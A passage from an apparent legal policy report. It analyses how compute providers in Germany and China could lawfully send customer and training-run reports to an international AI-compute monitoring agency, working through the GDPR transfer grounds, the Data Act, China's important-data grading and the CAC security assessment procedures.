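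#### How far the agency would resemble the EPO

The agency could copy much of the EPO's system, including the outside experts, the audits and the arbitration. The EDPB also encouraged the Commission to adopt more decisions for international organisations. The method of assessing government access would help an agency with Chinese and American members, because the Commission would examine the agency's rules for dealing with those governments and would not have to find that China or the United States protects data adequately.

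| | EPO | Agency with Chinese and US members |
|---|---|---|
| Members' human-rights commitments | All in the European Convention on Human Rights and Convention 108 | China and the United States in neither |
| Main use of the data | Granting patents, with much of the file made public | Tracing customers and split training runs, in confidence |
| Interest of police and intelligence services | No requests by May 2025 | Probably strong from the start |
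| Data-protection rules | Adopted in 2021 and audited | None |

The table's third row shows the most serious difference. A member government that suspected a foreign company of hiding a training run would want to know who owned the company and whom to question. If the agency passed on the German form with its names, EU residents' data could reach the Chinese or American government through a body that the Commission had declared safe. The Commission would probably expect firm limits on such disclosures, and those limits would make the agency less useful to the governments that fund it.

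The wait for an adequacy decision is another obstacle. The EPO received its decision four years after adopting its data-protection rules, although most of its members already followed the GDPR. A new agency would have no record of audits or of handling complaints, so the Commission could judge only its plans. The decision could also be challenged in court. The Court of Justice struck down adequacy decisions for the United States in 2015 and 2020 because of American surveillance law. The Commission must also review its decision on the EPO at least every four years and can suspend it if protection declines.

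### Agreements between public bodies

Without an adequacy decision, Article 46 allows transfers if the exporter provides appropriate safeguards and people have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. Two of these safeguards seem designed for an organisation like the agency. Article 46(2)(a) covers legally binding and enforceable instruments between public authorities or bodies, such as treaties. Article 46(3)(b) covers administrative arrangements between them, such as memoranda of understanding. These arrangements need not be legally binding, but a data-protection authority must approve them before anyone relies on them.

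The EDPB expects either kind of agreement to specify the purposes of the transfer, limit how long the recipient keeps the data and restrict onward disclosure. The agreement should also give people a way to complain and have an independent body supervise compliance. If an international organisation's immunity rules out going to court, binding arbitration can be used instead, and an independent unit inside the organisation can supervise compliance. A treaty setting up the agency could meet these conditions.

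The German provider still could not use the treaty, because both provisions require a public body on each side. An international organisation counts as one, but a private cloud company does not, and the EDPB's guidelines expressly exclude transfers from private entities to public bodies. The EDPB's notion of a public body can include universities, so a public university that rented out its supercomputer might be able to rely on the treaty while a commercial provider in the same city could not. A German regulator could also qualify if it collected the reports and forwarded them itself.

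The EDPB's guidelines also exclude transfers in the area of public security, defence or state security. If Germany described compute reports mainly as a matter of national defence, it could not assume that the guidelines applied to them.

### Contract clauses and the agency's immunity

Private companies commonly send data abroad under standard contractual clauses, which are model contracts adopted by the Commission under Article 46(2)(c). The current set dates from June 2021. The recipient promises to protect the data, and the people whose data is sent can enforce many of these promises even though they did not sign the contract. The contract is generally subject to the law and courts of an EU country, and the recipient agrees to cooperate with a European data-protection authority.

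An international organisation can hardly make these promises. It normally has immunity from legal process, so if Anna Keller sued the agency in a Berlin court for misusing her data, the court would have to dismiss the case unless the agency waived its immunity. The agency could waive it in advance for such claims, but other members might object to German judges examining how it handled confidential information about their companies. Without a waiver, the clauses would give Keller rights she could not enforce, which is not enough under Article 46.

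The Commission has said that its existing clauses do not apply to UN bodies, according to *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law* (2024), a letter from the UN's chief lawyer to the EDPB. The Commission has drafted separate clauses for sending data to international organisations, but the draft covers processors in the EU. The German provider is a controller for its customer records, so it would need different clauses.

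Tailor-made clauses under Article 46(3)(a) look more promising. A provider and the agency could write their own contract, with binding arbitration in place of the courts, and ask the competent data-protection authority to approve it. Private companies can use this ground, and the EDPB has accepted arbitration for the EPO and for agreements between public bodies, which suggests that regulators might accept it here too. But every contract needs approval, with the EDPB involved to keep decisions consistent across the EU. Providers could perhaps agree on one text with the agency and submit it together. The UN's experience suggests that the agency might refuse to sign.

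Chapter V contains several other grounds that are even less suitable for routine reports:

| Ground | Difficulty for the provider |
|---|---|
| Binding corporate rules | They cover a group of companies, which the agency could not join |
| Codes of conduct and certification | The agency would have to make binding and enforceable commitments, which raises the immunity problem again |
| Explicit consent | Every owner and contact would have to agree after learning the risks, and could withdraw |
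| Compelling legitimate interests | The transfer must not be repetitive and may concern only a limited number of people |

### The dispute with the United Nations and the Red Cross

The EU has acknowledged since 2018 that the GDPR does not apply directly to UN bodies, but the UN objects to what it calls indirect application. European companies and charities believe they must get a UN body to accept data-protection conditions before sending it data, which the UN sees as regulating it through its partners.

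The UN wrote to the EDPB in February and May 2020, and again in July 2021. The EDPB replied in October 2020 and November 2021. In its first reply, quoted in JD Supra's *How does GDPR apply to the transfer of personal data*, the EDPB promised to explore ways to clarify the rules for international organisations. It warned that this might take time because of *Schrems II*, the July 2020 judgment that struck down the second adequacy decision for the United States.

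In comments on the draft of Guidelines 05/2021, the United Nations (2022) argued that the data it holds are part of its archives and property, which treaties protect from interference by courts, governments and legislatures. It added that, under Article 103 of the UN Charter, member states' obligations under the Charter prevail over those under their other treaties, including the treaties that created the EU. The UN asked the EDPB to exclude it from the guidelines and write separate ones assuring its partners that they would not face sanctions for sending it data.

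The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a narrower objection to the draft's third criterion, which covered an importer that was in a third country or was an international organisation, "irrespective of whether or not this importer is subject to the GDPR". The ICRC argued that this wording treated international organisations like private companies abroad, which the GDPR can sometimes bind directly. It wanted the EDPB to treat them more like foreign states, with their own rules and legal systems, and proposed moving the phrase to apply only to importers in third countries.

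In February 2023, the EDPB adopted the ICRC's wording almost exactly. The final guidelines also acknowledge that the GDPR does not override international law on privileges and immunities, but still apply Chapter V to transfers to international organisations. The ICRC had itself written that Chapter V's protections remained necessary because the GDPR could not apply to the organisation once it had the data.

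The UN wrote again in February 2024, after seeing the Commission's draft clauses for international organisations. It said the clauses had "insurmountable legal difficulties" because they would place its contracts under EU law and let individuals enforce GDPR rights against it. It also rejected a model agreement for transfers from EU institutions.

The EDPB's chair, Talus (2024), replied on 23 May 2024 that anyone subject to EU law must follow Chapter V when sending data to an international organisation. She pointed out that existing guidance accepted alternatives to courts and national regulators. The draft clauses were an informal working document, begun at the request of international organisations, and nobody would have to use them. She did not offer the separate guidelines the UN had requested.

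The UN and the EDPB are partly talking about different parties. The UN is right that its immunity protects it from European regulators, but the EDPB is concerned with the European sender, which has no such immunity. If the agency refused to accept any conditions, any fine would fall on the German provider.

A new agency would also have a weaker case than the UN. EJIL: Talk!, an international-law blog, explains that the EU has not joined the UN Charter or the 1946 treaty on the UN's immunities, though EU law requires compliance with the Charter in certain cases. This duty comes partly from Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which protects member states' obligations under treaties they signed before 1958 or before joining the EU. The agency's treaty would be much newer. The agency also could not rely on Article 103 of the Charter in the same way, unless the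 duty to report came from the Charter itself, for example through a binding Security Council decision.

### The public-interest exception

Article 49 allows transfers in specific situations without an adequacy decision or safeguards. The most relevant provision is Article 49(1)(d), which covers transfers necessary for important reasons of public interest. EU law or the law of a member state to which the controller is subject must recognise that interest, so the provider could not rely on an interest that only the agency or a foreign government recognised.

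Detecting dangerous AI training would probably qualify as a public interest under Article 49 of the GDPR if the EU or Germany joined the treaty. In its 2018 guidelines on that article, the EDPB wrote that an international agreement to cooperate towards a goal can indicate a public interest if the EU or its member states are parties. The AI Act already treats the most capable general-purpose models as a potential source of systemic risk. The GDPR's examples of transfers in the public interest include exchanges between tax, competition and financial authorities, and contact tracing for infectious diseases.

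The main obstacle to using the Article 49 exceptions is how often providers would report. The EDPB reads all the exceptions restrictively and says they mainly concern occasional, non-repetitive processing. Under the specimen assumptions, providers in Germany would file 200 forms a year, with up to 1,000 names, which would be a permanent reporting system.

The public-interest exception could reasonably be read to allow repeated transfers, because the GDPR's preamble expressly limits some other exceptions, such as those for contracts and legal claims, to occasional transfers but does not limit this one. The contact-tracing example also suggests that one emergency could justify many transfers. The EDPB recognised this difference between the exceptions in its 2018 guidelines but still warned against using the public-interest exception for large-scale, systematic transfers. In 2022 the United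 Nations asked the EDPB to confirm that there was no limit on how often such transfers to UN bodies could take place, but the final guidelines do not confirm this.

The exception is therefore better suited to particular cases. If the agency suspected from coded reports that one customer had split a training run among three countries, and asked the provider who owned that customer, the request would be specific and easier to defend as necessary. A provider that relied on Article 49 for every quarterly or per-run filing would take a considerable legal risk, even with a treaty in force.

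### Orders from the agency and Article 48

Article 48, the GDPR's blocking provision, requires a foreign order for personal data to be based on an international agreement. It covers orders from courts and administrative authorities "of a third country", as quoted in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). An order from the US Commerce Department to the German provider would clearly fall under it.

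Article 48 probably would not cover an order from the agency. It mentions only third countries, whereas Article 44 and much of the rest of Chapter V refer to "a third country or an international organisation", so the legislators apparently chose to leave international organisations out. Article 48 also requires an agreement between the "requesting third country" and the EU or a member state, which is hard to apply to a body like the agency.

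One could argue that Article 48 does cover the agency's orders, since its purpose is to stop foreign authorities from bypassing European law. The ICRC's comparison of international organisations with foreign states might support this. But the answer would make little practical difference. If Germany or the EU had joined the agency's treaty, and the treaty authorised such orders, it would probably serve as the international agreement that Article 48 requires. If neither had joined, the agency would have no way to enforce an order in Germany. Either way, the provider would still need a lawful basis under Article 6 and a ground for transfer.

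### The national-security exclusion

Governments might try to avoid all these conditions by declaring compute reports a matter of national security. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Under Article 2(2)(a), the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example.

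A 2006 judgment of the Court of Justice seems to support this approach. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines to give its customs authority access to passenger data. The EU made an agreement with the United States, and the Commission adopted an adequacy decision. The Court annulled that decision because the transfers served public security and so fell outside the data-protection directive that preceded the GDPR, even though private airlines had collected the data for commercial reasons. A compute provider reporting its customers to the agency would be in a similar position.

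The Court has since taken a different view of private companies. In *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, both decided in October 2020, it considered national laws that made telecoms companies keep customers' data or pass them to security and intelligence agencies. The governments argued that EU law did not apply, but the Court held that it did, because these national laws required private companies to process data. The answer would have been different if the state had collected the data directly, without imposing duties on the companies.

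Those cases mainly concerned a directive on privacy in electronic communications, so they do not decide exactly how the GDPR's exclusion applies to a compute provider. But in *La Quadrature du Net* the Court pointed out that the GDPR itself covers private parties that process data for security purposes, and declined to follow the reasoning of the 2006 case. In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), it added that the exclusion in Article 2(2)(a) must be read strictly. If a German law ordered providers to report, the GDPR would therefore probably still apply to the providers' part of the process.

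If a German intelligence service already had the information and shared it with the agency to protect national security, the sharing might fall outside the GDPR. The GDPR would still apply to the provider's earlier disclosure to the service.

Germany could also use Article 23 of the GDPR, which lets member states restrict certain rights for national security and other important interests. For example, Germany could let providers delay telling a customer's owners about a report when the notice would alert someone hiding a training run. But Article 23 does not allow exceptions to Chapter V, so the provider would still need a ground for the transfer.

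### Part B and Article 32 of the Data Act

When the customer is an ordinary company, most of Part B falls outside the GDPR, including the number of chips and the length of the run. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, has a separate rule for non-personal data. Article 32(1) requires providers of data processing services, which include most cloud services, to take adequate measures to prevent international and third-country governmental access to such data held in the EU, or transfer of the data, where the access or transfer would conflict with EU or national law.

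Article 32(2) closely resembles Article 48 of the GDPR and also makes enforcement of a foreign order depend on an international agreement. Without one, and if compliance would risk a conflict with EU or national law, Article 32(3) lets the provider comply only under three conditions:

- The foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and to give reasons showing that it is proportionate.
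- A foreign court can review the provider's objections.
- That court can take account of the interests that EU or national law protects.

The provider must then hand over no more than the minimum and normally tell the customer first.

Whether these rules cover Part B depends partly on the provider's business. The Data Act defines a data processing service as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that a customer can obtain quickly and with little effort. An ordinary cloud service fits this definition. Leasing an entire building of 50,000 chips to one customer for several years may not, and renting out only floor space and electricity almost certainly does not.

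It is also debatable whether Article 32 covers the provider's own records. The chapter containing it applies to any non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU, which would include chip allocations and power readings. However, the duty to notify customers refers to requests for the customer's data, which suggests that the legislators were thinking mainly of files customers store in the cloud. It seems safer for a provider to assume that its own records are covered.

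Even so, Article 32 would probably not stop a compulsory report. Its second and third paragraphs concern orders from third countries, so they exclude the agency for the same reason that Article 48 does. The first paragraph might cover the agency because it includes the word "international", but it applies only if the transfer conflicts with another law. The most likely conflict is with trade-secret law, since competitors can learn a great deal from the size and timing of a training run. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive treats a disclosure as lawful when EU or national law requires or allows it, so a German reporting statute that covered disclosure to the agency would generally remove this conflict.

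The Digital Omnibus would amend the Data Act as well as the GDPR, but until legislators adopt it, the Data Act's existing Article 32 applies. A provider that sent Part B voluntarily would face more legal risk than one complying with a statute. It might breach its confidentiality agreement with the customer, disclose a trade secret unlawfully and, if Article 32(1) covers the agency, violate the Data Act.

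## Deciding whether a report is important data in China

Part B of the specimen form is the part most likely to cause legal problems for a Chinese provider, although it causes few for a German provider under the GDPR. China's data-export rules restrict only personal information and important data (University of Hong Kong, 2025, summarising answers that the CAC published in April 2025). If the number of chips or the site of the data centre is important data, the provider must keep that record in China unless the CAC approves its export in a security assessment. If it is general data, the provider can send it under those rules, although the blocking provision, Article 36 of the Data Security Law, may still apply.

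### Three grades and the harm test

Article 21 of the Data Security Law grades data by their importance to economic and social development, and by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered, destroyed or misused them. *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data* (Huld, 2024) describes how the national standard GB/T 43697-2024, which took effect on 1 October 2024, applies this test.

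Data count as important if they concern a particular field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale, and if leaking them may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. Data that affect only one organisation or individual citizens do not usually count as important. Core data have wider coverage, or greater precision, scale and depth, and using or sharing them illegally may directly affect political security. All other data are general data.

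The standard combines the kind of harm with its severity in a table, which KPMG (2024) reproduces in Chinese:

| What a leak would harm | Particularly severe harm | Severe harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| The economy, social order or the public interest | Core | Important | General |
| Only an organisation's or individual's interests | General | General | General |

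A compute report can be general data even if leaking it would destroy a customer's lead over its competitors, provided that only the customer is harmed. If a leak would directly harm national security, even slightly, the data are at least important. CISTEC (2024), a Japanese centre for information on export controls, translated the rules around this table, including a note that large-scale harm to organisations or individuals may also affect national security or the economy.

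The standard sets no numerical thresholds for severity. A draft guide for financial information services describes general harm to national security as a threat to political, military, economic, technological or resource security. It describes severe harm as a serious threat to any of these, or harm involving a key area of national security. The draft does not cover cloud providers, but if the telecoms regulator took a similar approach, the difference between important and core data would depend on whether an official considered a threat serious.

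### How a provider learns the grade

A company first applies the rules of its own sector, then uses the national standard where those rules have gaps. If it works in several sectors, it must consult the rules of each. A Chinese cloud company could fall under the telecoms rules, because it needs a telecoms licence to run data centres, and also under the rules for software and information-technology services.

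The CAC described the procedure on 30 May 2025. A regulator publishes rules for identifying and reporting important data, or tells a company directly to look for such data. The company then reports what it finds, and the regulator confirms the result. According to Lusheng Law Firm's *CAC Reaffirms Identification Rules For Important Data* (2025), companies have no duty to identify important data or submit it for assessment if their sector has no such rules and no authority has contacted them. Loeb & Loeb (2025) add that the CAC will not penalise a company in this position for failing to identify important data.

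Under Article 2 of the CAC's March 2024 provisions on cross-border data, a company need not apply to have data assessed as important data if the relevant authorities or regions have neither identified nor publicly announced it as important (Arnold & Porter, 2025).

The exemption gives a compute provider less protection than it appears to, because the telecoms sector has a published guide. The CAC's answers exempt a provider from identifying and reporting important data only if its sector has no such rules. It therefore seems safer for a provider to apply the guide and wait for the regulator's decision before exporting anything the guide might cover. A provider could argue that the guide announces criteria rather than particular data, so Article 2 still protects it until the regulator confirms that its chip records are important. But under that reading, a provider could avoid an assessment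 by never reporting those records.

Even a provider with a good case under Article 2 could lose the exemption at any time if a regulator notified it that compute reports are important data. Loeb & Loeb write that a company that wants to continue exporting after such a notice must submit a security assessment within two months. An agency that relied on Chinese reports could therefore have its supply interrupted without any change in Chinese legislation.

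The criteria may also change soon. In June 2026, three Chinese government bodies announced plans for national standards on identifying important data in several industries, including telecoms, according to MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026).

### Annex G of the national standard

Annex G of GB/T 43697-2024 lists eighteen criteria, lettered a to r, for identifying important data. A company should first apply the harm test and then consider these criteria, any one of which can be enough to identify data as important. The prefix "GB/T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but Mondaq reports that the CAC refers companies to it.

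None of the criteria mentions rented computing power. Six could nevertheless apply to a compute report:

| Item | Criterion, shortened | Most exposed part of the form |
|---|---|---|
| e | Protection of key sites, or undisclosed locations, that terrorists or criminals could exploit | Site |
| f | China's scientific and technological strength, or its international competitiveness | Chips and operations |
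| g | Operation, core hardware and supply chain of critical information infrastructure | Site and chips |
| h | Lists of sensitive customers, such as government and defence bodies, that could help an attacker | Customer's name |
| o | Unpublished statistics on key sectors, or trade secrets of key companies | Chips and operations, especially in yearly totals |
| q | Other data that may affect various kinds of security, including that of AI | Potentially all of Part B |

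In item g, "critical information infrastructure" means networks and systems that the authorities have designated as vital, for example in energy, finance or communications. Their operators would normally know of the designation, but a foreign reader of the form might not.

Item q is the hardest to apply. The standard treats AI security as part of national security, so any direct harm to AI security would make data at least important, but the criterion does not define such harm. A Chinese official might worry that the form shows a rival government where the country's largest models are being trained. A supporter of the agency could reply that international reporting makes AI safer. The wording permits both arguments. Linklaters' *China* (2024) noted that AI security was absent from a draft of the criteria that had leaked a year earlier.

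### The telecoms guide

The most specific criteria are in YD/T 3867-2024, a guide from the ministry that regulates telecoms and manufacturing. The catalogue entry *YD/T 3867-2024 English PDF* lists it as issued on 5 July 2024 and effective from 1 October 2024. Its 2021 predecessor covered only basic telecoms companies, but the new guide also covers holders of other telecoms licences, including operators of internet data centres (互联网数据中心).

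The approval draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Guidelines for identification of key data in telecommunication field*, has no criterion for computing power or for customer records as such. It mentions cloud platforms (云平台) only in its definition of important network facilities and information systems. Most of its relevant criteria depend on this definition, which a compute provider's facility could meet in several ways:

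- It is a data centre with storage of at least 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes) or at least 10,000 server racks (服务器机架数10000台以上).
- It belongs to a company worth at least 10 billion yuan, or with at least 100 million active users, and the network has a security grading of level three or higher.
- It is critical information infrastructure in the telecoms sector.
- The regulator has designated it as important.

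An AI data centre can easily stay under the 10,000-rack threshold, because each rack holds many AI chips. The specimen's 50,000 chips would fill about 1,600 racks at 32 chips per rack, or about 700 at 72 per rack. At 32 per rack, a site with only AI chips could hold 320,000 of them before reaching the threshold. Storage might bring a site over the threshold sooner, since developers keep large amounts of training data and many saved versions of their models.

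A report would probably count as important data more often because of the company's value. Ten billion yuan is roughly $1.4 billion, and China's largest cloud companies are worth many times that. Whether their reports count would depend mainly on the network's security grading.

Once a facility counts as important, the guide covers much of Part B:

| Field | Closest criterion in the guide | Does it fit? |
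|---|---|---|
| Site | Detailed construction data on equipment rooms (机房的详细基建类数据) | Doubtful, since an address is not detailed construction data |
| Chip type and number | Performance parameters (性能参数数据) and resource data (资源数据) | Probably |
| Dates | Operating information (运行信息) | Probably |
| Estimated operations | Performance parameters and operating statistics | Probably |
| Workload type | Monitoring and analysis data (监测分析数据) | Probably, if the provider inferred it from power and network use |
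| Stated purpose | None | Not under these criteria |

A provider could object that the form describes one customer's share of the facility, whereas the guide is about the whole facility. This objection is fair when the customer rents 500 of 100,000 chips, but it is weaker when the customer rents half the building for three months, because a description of its share is then almost the same as a description of the facility.

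The approval draft's wording may differ slightly from that of the published guide. However, the management measures for Beijing's data-export list (2026) cite YD/T 3867-2024 and give similar examples from it, including performance parameters, monitoring data and operating statistics for important facilities. The published guide therefore appears to keep the draft's main criteria.

The names in Part A would not make the report important data under the telecoms guide. The guide treats personal data as important if they cover at least one million people, or at least 100,000 if they describe certain characteristics. The specimen has only 1,000 Chinese names a year.

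### Software and IT services

A provider may also have to consult the criteria for industry. MLex's *China unveils new standards for identifying important data in industrial sector* (2025) describes guidelines from the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center that include criteria for software and IT services. They cover information on AI-related security, supply chains and industrial competitiveness, as well as the core designs and source code of export-controlled technology.

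A compute report contains no source code or chip designs, so the criteria covering those should not apply. Its list of chip types is closer to supply-chain data. For the electronics industry, Beijing's measures list the share of key components and equipment made in China (国产化率) as an example of important data. One report can show that a single customer used Chinese or American chips, and enough reports together would show how far the country still depends on foreign chips.

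### Beijing's list of restricted exports

Since March 2024, free-trade zones, where the government tries out lighter economic rules, have been able to publish "negative lists" of data that need approval for export. Companies in the industries a list covers can export data not on the list without an assessment once they have completed a local filing. Reed Smith (2026) counts ten provincial-level zones with such lists. Shanghai's covers reinsurance, shipping, trade and commerce, and meteorology, so it has no provisions specific to AI providers, but Beijing's has a part on AI.

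The first Beijing list dates from August 2024. The second, of 8 May 2026, replaced it and covers companies throughout the city in nine industries. In both, the AI part has the heading "AI training data" (人工智能训练数据). The Beijing municipal government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, as the second version is officially called, includes two kinds of important data in that part:

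- High-value, sensitive data from research and development that bear on the industry's competitiveness, including source code, foundation-model data and test data.
- Audio, images and text whose leak or misuse may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety.

The notes limit the AI part to exports of training data by companies in the AI field. They define training data as the personal information and important data in the samples used as input to train a model. The number of chips used for that training does not fit this definition. The reference to source code and test data is broader and hard to reconcile with the notes, but it still concerns what a developer creates during research, not its cloud provider's allocation records.

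The equivalent part of the Beijing municipal government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) had almost the same scope, but it also listed export-controlled technology as a separate item. The second version covers that technology in a note that refers companies to the export-control and foreign-trade laws. Neither version has an item for renting or using computing power.

Under the measures, only data that the list covers but does not restrict may leave freely after a filing. Data outside the list's scope remains subject to the ordinary national rules. The AI part of the list concerns only training data, so a Beijing provider's compute reports probably fall outside the list's scope. The provider then could not export them freely after a filing and would have to return to the telecoms guide.

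A provider could still ask the Beijing authorities to confirm its reading. District officials have ten working days to make an initial assessment, which the city must then approve, and a successful filing lasts three years. A filing would give the provider more certainty than its own interpretation does. It would not protect the provider completely, because under Article 16 of the measures officials must promptly add exported data to the list if the data affect, or may affect, national security.

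### Grading the specimen report

Suppose the specimen customer is an ordinary commercial company, its provider's site does not count as an important facility, and no regulator has given notice about such reports. A single form would then probably be general data, because leaking it would mainly hurt the customer. If the same training run took place at an important facility, much of Part B would probably be important data under the telecoms guide.

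The customer's identity can also affect whether a report is important data. The Beijing measures list records of military-industry and government customers as an example of important data in internet services. Under the national standard, a company must assign the highest grade that any relevant factor requires, so one sensitive field can raise the grade of the whole form.

The picture changes again when one provider sends a year of reports. Assume that it files 50 of the 200 forms from China, all for runs of the specimen's size. On average, those runs keep about 616,000 chips busy:

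50 runs × 50,000 chips × 90 days ÷ 365 days ≈ 616,000 chips

The reader can also add up the chips used in overlapping runs. If fifteen runs take place on the same day, the provider must have at least 750,000 chips, and the site field shows where they are. This information is much closer to the unpublished statistics on core business (核心业务) in the telecoms guide, and for a leading provider it may also be a trade secret of a key company under Annex G. It would probably be important data even if each facility stayed below the guide's thresholds.

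Together, the 200 Chinese forms would show where China trains its largest models, how quickly its capacity is growing and which chips it relies on. A foreign government could use them to judge whether its export controls were working, or to choose targets for sabotage. The full set would almost certainly be important data. The authorities could well treat it as core data, for which they would only need to conclude that a leak would severely harm national security.

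| Material sent abroad | Probable grade |
|---|---|
| One commercial run at an ordinary site | General |
| One run at an important facility | Important |
| One large provider's 50 runs in a year | Important |
| All 200 Chinese runs in a year | Important, possibly core |

### Why aggregation raises the grade

Harmless records can become sensitive when combined. Huld explains that the national standard requires companies to consider the effect of combining data from several fields, groups or regions. The telecoms guide's definition of important data also includes data derived from aggregation and analysis.

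The trade and logistics part of Beijing's second list covers customs data on leading companies in fields such as AI and chip manufacturing. These count as important data when a logistics company handles a quarter of a leading company's import and export records for the year, or more than 1,000 of that company's declarations. The rule does not apply to compute providers, but a regulator could easily write a similar one based on a provider's share of a developer's training runs or of national computing power.

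The agency poses an unusual problem because each provider would export only its own forms, but the agency would add them up abroad to get the national total. A provider might reasonably argue that it can grade only the data it holds, since it cannot know what its competitors report. But the ministry could see the whole arrangement and would probably consider what the agency could learn from the combined reports. It could then designate every compute report as important data, including one about a modest run at an ordinary site.

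If a Chinese ministry collected the forms and forwarded them in a single file, the national total would already exist inside China, so the file would be important or core data before it left the country. Core data come under stricter rules, and Article 19 of the Beijing measures excludes them from the export list.

### When state-secrets law applies instead

Some reports may fall outside this grading system. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets covers matters that concern national security and interests, that authorities have classified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group of people may know for a set time. The telecoms guide excludes state secrets and military and government data, which it leaves to separate state rules, and Beijing's criteria apply only to unclassified data.

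Suppose a military research institute rents the 50,000 chips. The institute may have classified the project, its purpose or even the existence of the contract, and would normally tell the provider. If so, the CAC's security assessment would be the wrong procedure, because approval to export important data does not declassify a secret. Deleting the institute's name might not help if the site and dates would still reveal the project.

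A provider also can't safely assume that data is unrestricted because Annex G omits it. Linklaters found that the leaked draft included undisclosed government, intelligence and law-enforcement data, but the final version did not. The firm initially guessed that the authorities had moved this data into a stricter category, such as core data or state secrets.

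## Getting Chinese approval to send the report abroad

A Chinese provider may need two approvals before it sends the specimen form to the agency. The CAC must clear the export in a security assessment if the form contains important data, and sometimes if it contains personal information. If the agency counts as a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body, China's blocking provisions require separate approval from the authorities, and passing the CAC's assessment does not by itself meet that requirement.

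### Who must apply for a security assessment

*Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (Hao, 2024) gives the current rules, which date from March 2024, in English. Under Article 7, a provider must apply for approval before it exports any important data. It must also apply if, since 1 January of the current year, it has exported the personal information of at least one million people or the sensitive personal information of at least 10,000. Operators of critical information infrastructure must apply before exporting any personal information, unless one of a few exemptions applies.

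Letting the agency's staff read the form on a server in Shanghai would probably not avoid the assessment. Under a 2025 official draft guide for the car industry, searching or downloading data stored in China counts as an export if an organisation abroad does it. Using an office in Hong Kong would not avoid the assessment either, because Chinese data law treats Hong Kong as outside the mainland's borders.

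### The assessment step by step

The procedure comes from the CAC's 2022 measures, as translated in DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022):

1. The provider assesses the risks itself. It considers whether the export is lawful and necessary, what harm a leak could do, and whether the recipient has promised to protect the data and can do so.
2. It files an application letter, its self-assessment and the legal document it intends to conclude with the recipient. These go to the CAC's office in its province.
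3. The provincial office has five working days to check that the file is complete. The national CAC then has seven working days to decide whether to accept it.
4. The CAC assesses the export together with the relevant ministries and specialist agencies. It has 45 working days from the notice of acceptance, and can take longer if the case is complicated or the provider has to correct its papers.
5. A provider that disagrees with the result has 15 working days to request reconsideration. The outcome of that is final.

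An official template requires the provider to complete the self-assessment within the three months before filing. Most of the template covers information the provider already has, such as its shareholders, data centres and network links. But it also covers any further recipients abroad, so the provider would have to explain which member governments could see the reports, information it could get only from the agency.

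The time limits add up to 57 working days, or about 80 calendar days. If a provider applied on the first day of the specimen's 90-day run, it would hear the result about ten days before the run ended, if nothing went wrong. But it would not have to apply for each run, because an approval covers a described series of exports for three years.

### What the CAC weighs, and how often it refuses

The CAC examines the purpose of the export, the amount and sensitivity of the data, and the legal document. It also considers the data-security laws and "cybersecurity environment" of the recipient's country. These country-based criteria are poorly suited to an international organisation, because immunity largely shields its files from the host country's law. The CAC would probably be more interested in which governments' officials could read the files, and it could consider this because the measures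 let it examine any other matter it thinks relevant.

The measures do not list every ground for refusal. A provider that deliberately submits false material fails automatically, and the CAC can end the assessment if a provider does not correct its documents. Otherwise, important data may be exported if this will not endanger national security or the public interest, according to the CAC's answers of April 2025, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. For personal information, the CAC also considers whether the sender needs to export each item. It might find a contact's telephone number unnecessary if the agency already has her email address.

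By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 assessments, of which 44 involved important data. It refused seven of those 44 projects (16%), but approved only 325 of the 509 items of important data they contained (64%). This suggests that it often approves a project but removes some of the items. A compute provider might therefore receive permission to report the dates and the type of workload but not the site or the number of chips, and such a report would be of little use to the agency.

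These figures may also make approval look easier than it would be for compute reports. Companies that expected a refusal may never have applied, and nothing in the figures indicates that any applicant wanted to send regular reports on China's AI capacity to a body with American members.

### How long an approval lasts

The 2024 rules extended the validity of an approval from two years to three. To extend it for another three years, a provider must apply at least 60 working days before it expires. According to National Law Review's *China Releases Updated Guidance on the Application for Security Assessment* (2025), an extension also requires that the purpose, scope and recipient stay the same and that there has been no major incident. Over the next three years, neither the volume of important data nor the number of people whose personal information the provider exports may exceed the approved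 figure by more than 20%.

For the provider in the earlier example, which files 50 forms a year, approval would cover 150 forms over three years, and an extension could cover up to 180 forms of the same length. If the agency began asking for weekly updates during each 90-day run, the provider would file about 13 forms per run and would need a new assessment.

A provider must apply to the CAC again before its three-year approval expires if the purpose or scope of the export changes in a way that affects security, if the recipient wants to keep the data for longer, or if a change in the law of the recipient's country affects the data's security. So if the agency's members voted to add a field to the form, or to keep reports for ten years instead of five, every Chinese provider with an approval might have to apply again. The CAC can also order a provider to stop exporting if it decides that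 the transfers no longer meet the requirements.

Under measures in force since 20 August 2026, a provider that handles important data must also assess its data-security risks every year (CMS, *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment*, 2026).

A provider that exports important data without approval risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan under Article 46 of the Data Security Law. In serious cases the fine is 1 million to 10 million yuan (at most about $1.5 million), and the authorities can revoke the company's business licence. Losing the licence would harm a large cloud company far more than the fine.

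### What the agency would have to promise

The legal document is the part of the application that depends most on the agency. Article 9 of the 2022 measures lists the terms it must include at a minimum, and nearly all of them would restrict what the agency could do with a report.

| Required term | Likely difficulty for the agency |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope of use | It could not use the reports for a new kind of investigation without fresh approval |
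| Place and length of storage, and what happens afterwards | It needs old reports to recognise split training runs |
| Limits on passing the data on | Member governments will want to see what it finds |
| Security measures if control, law or circumstances change | New members may join, or the host state may change its laws |
| Remedies, liability for breach and dispute settlement | It would probably be immune from suit |
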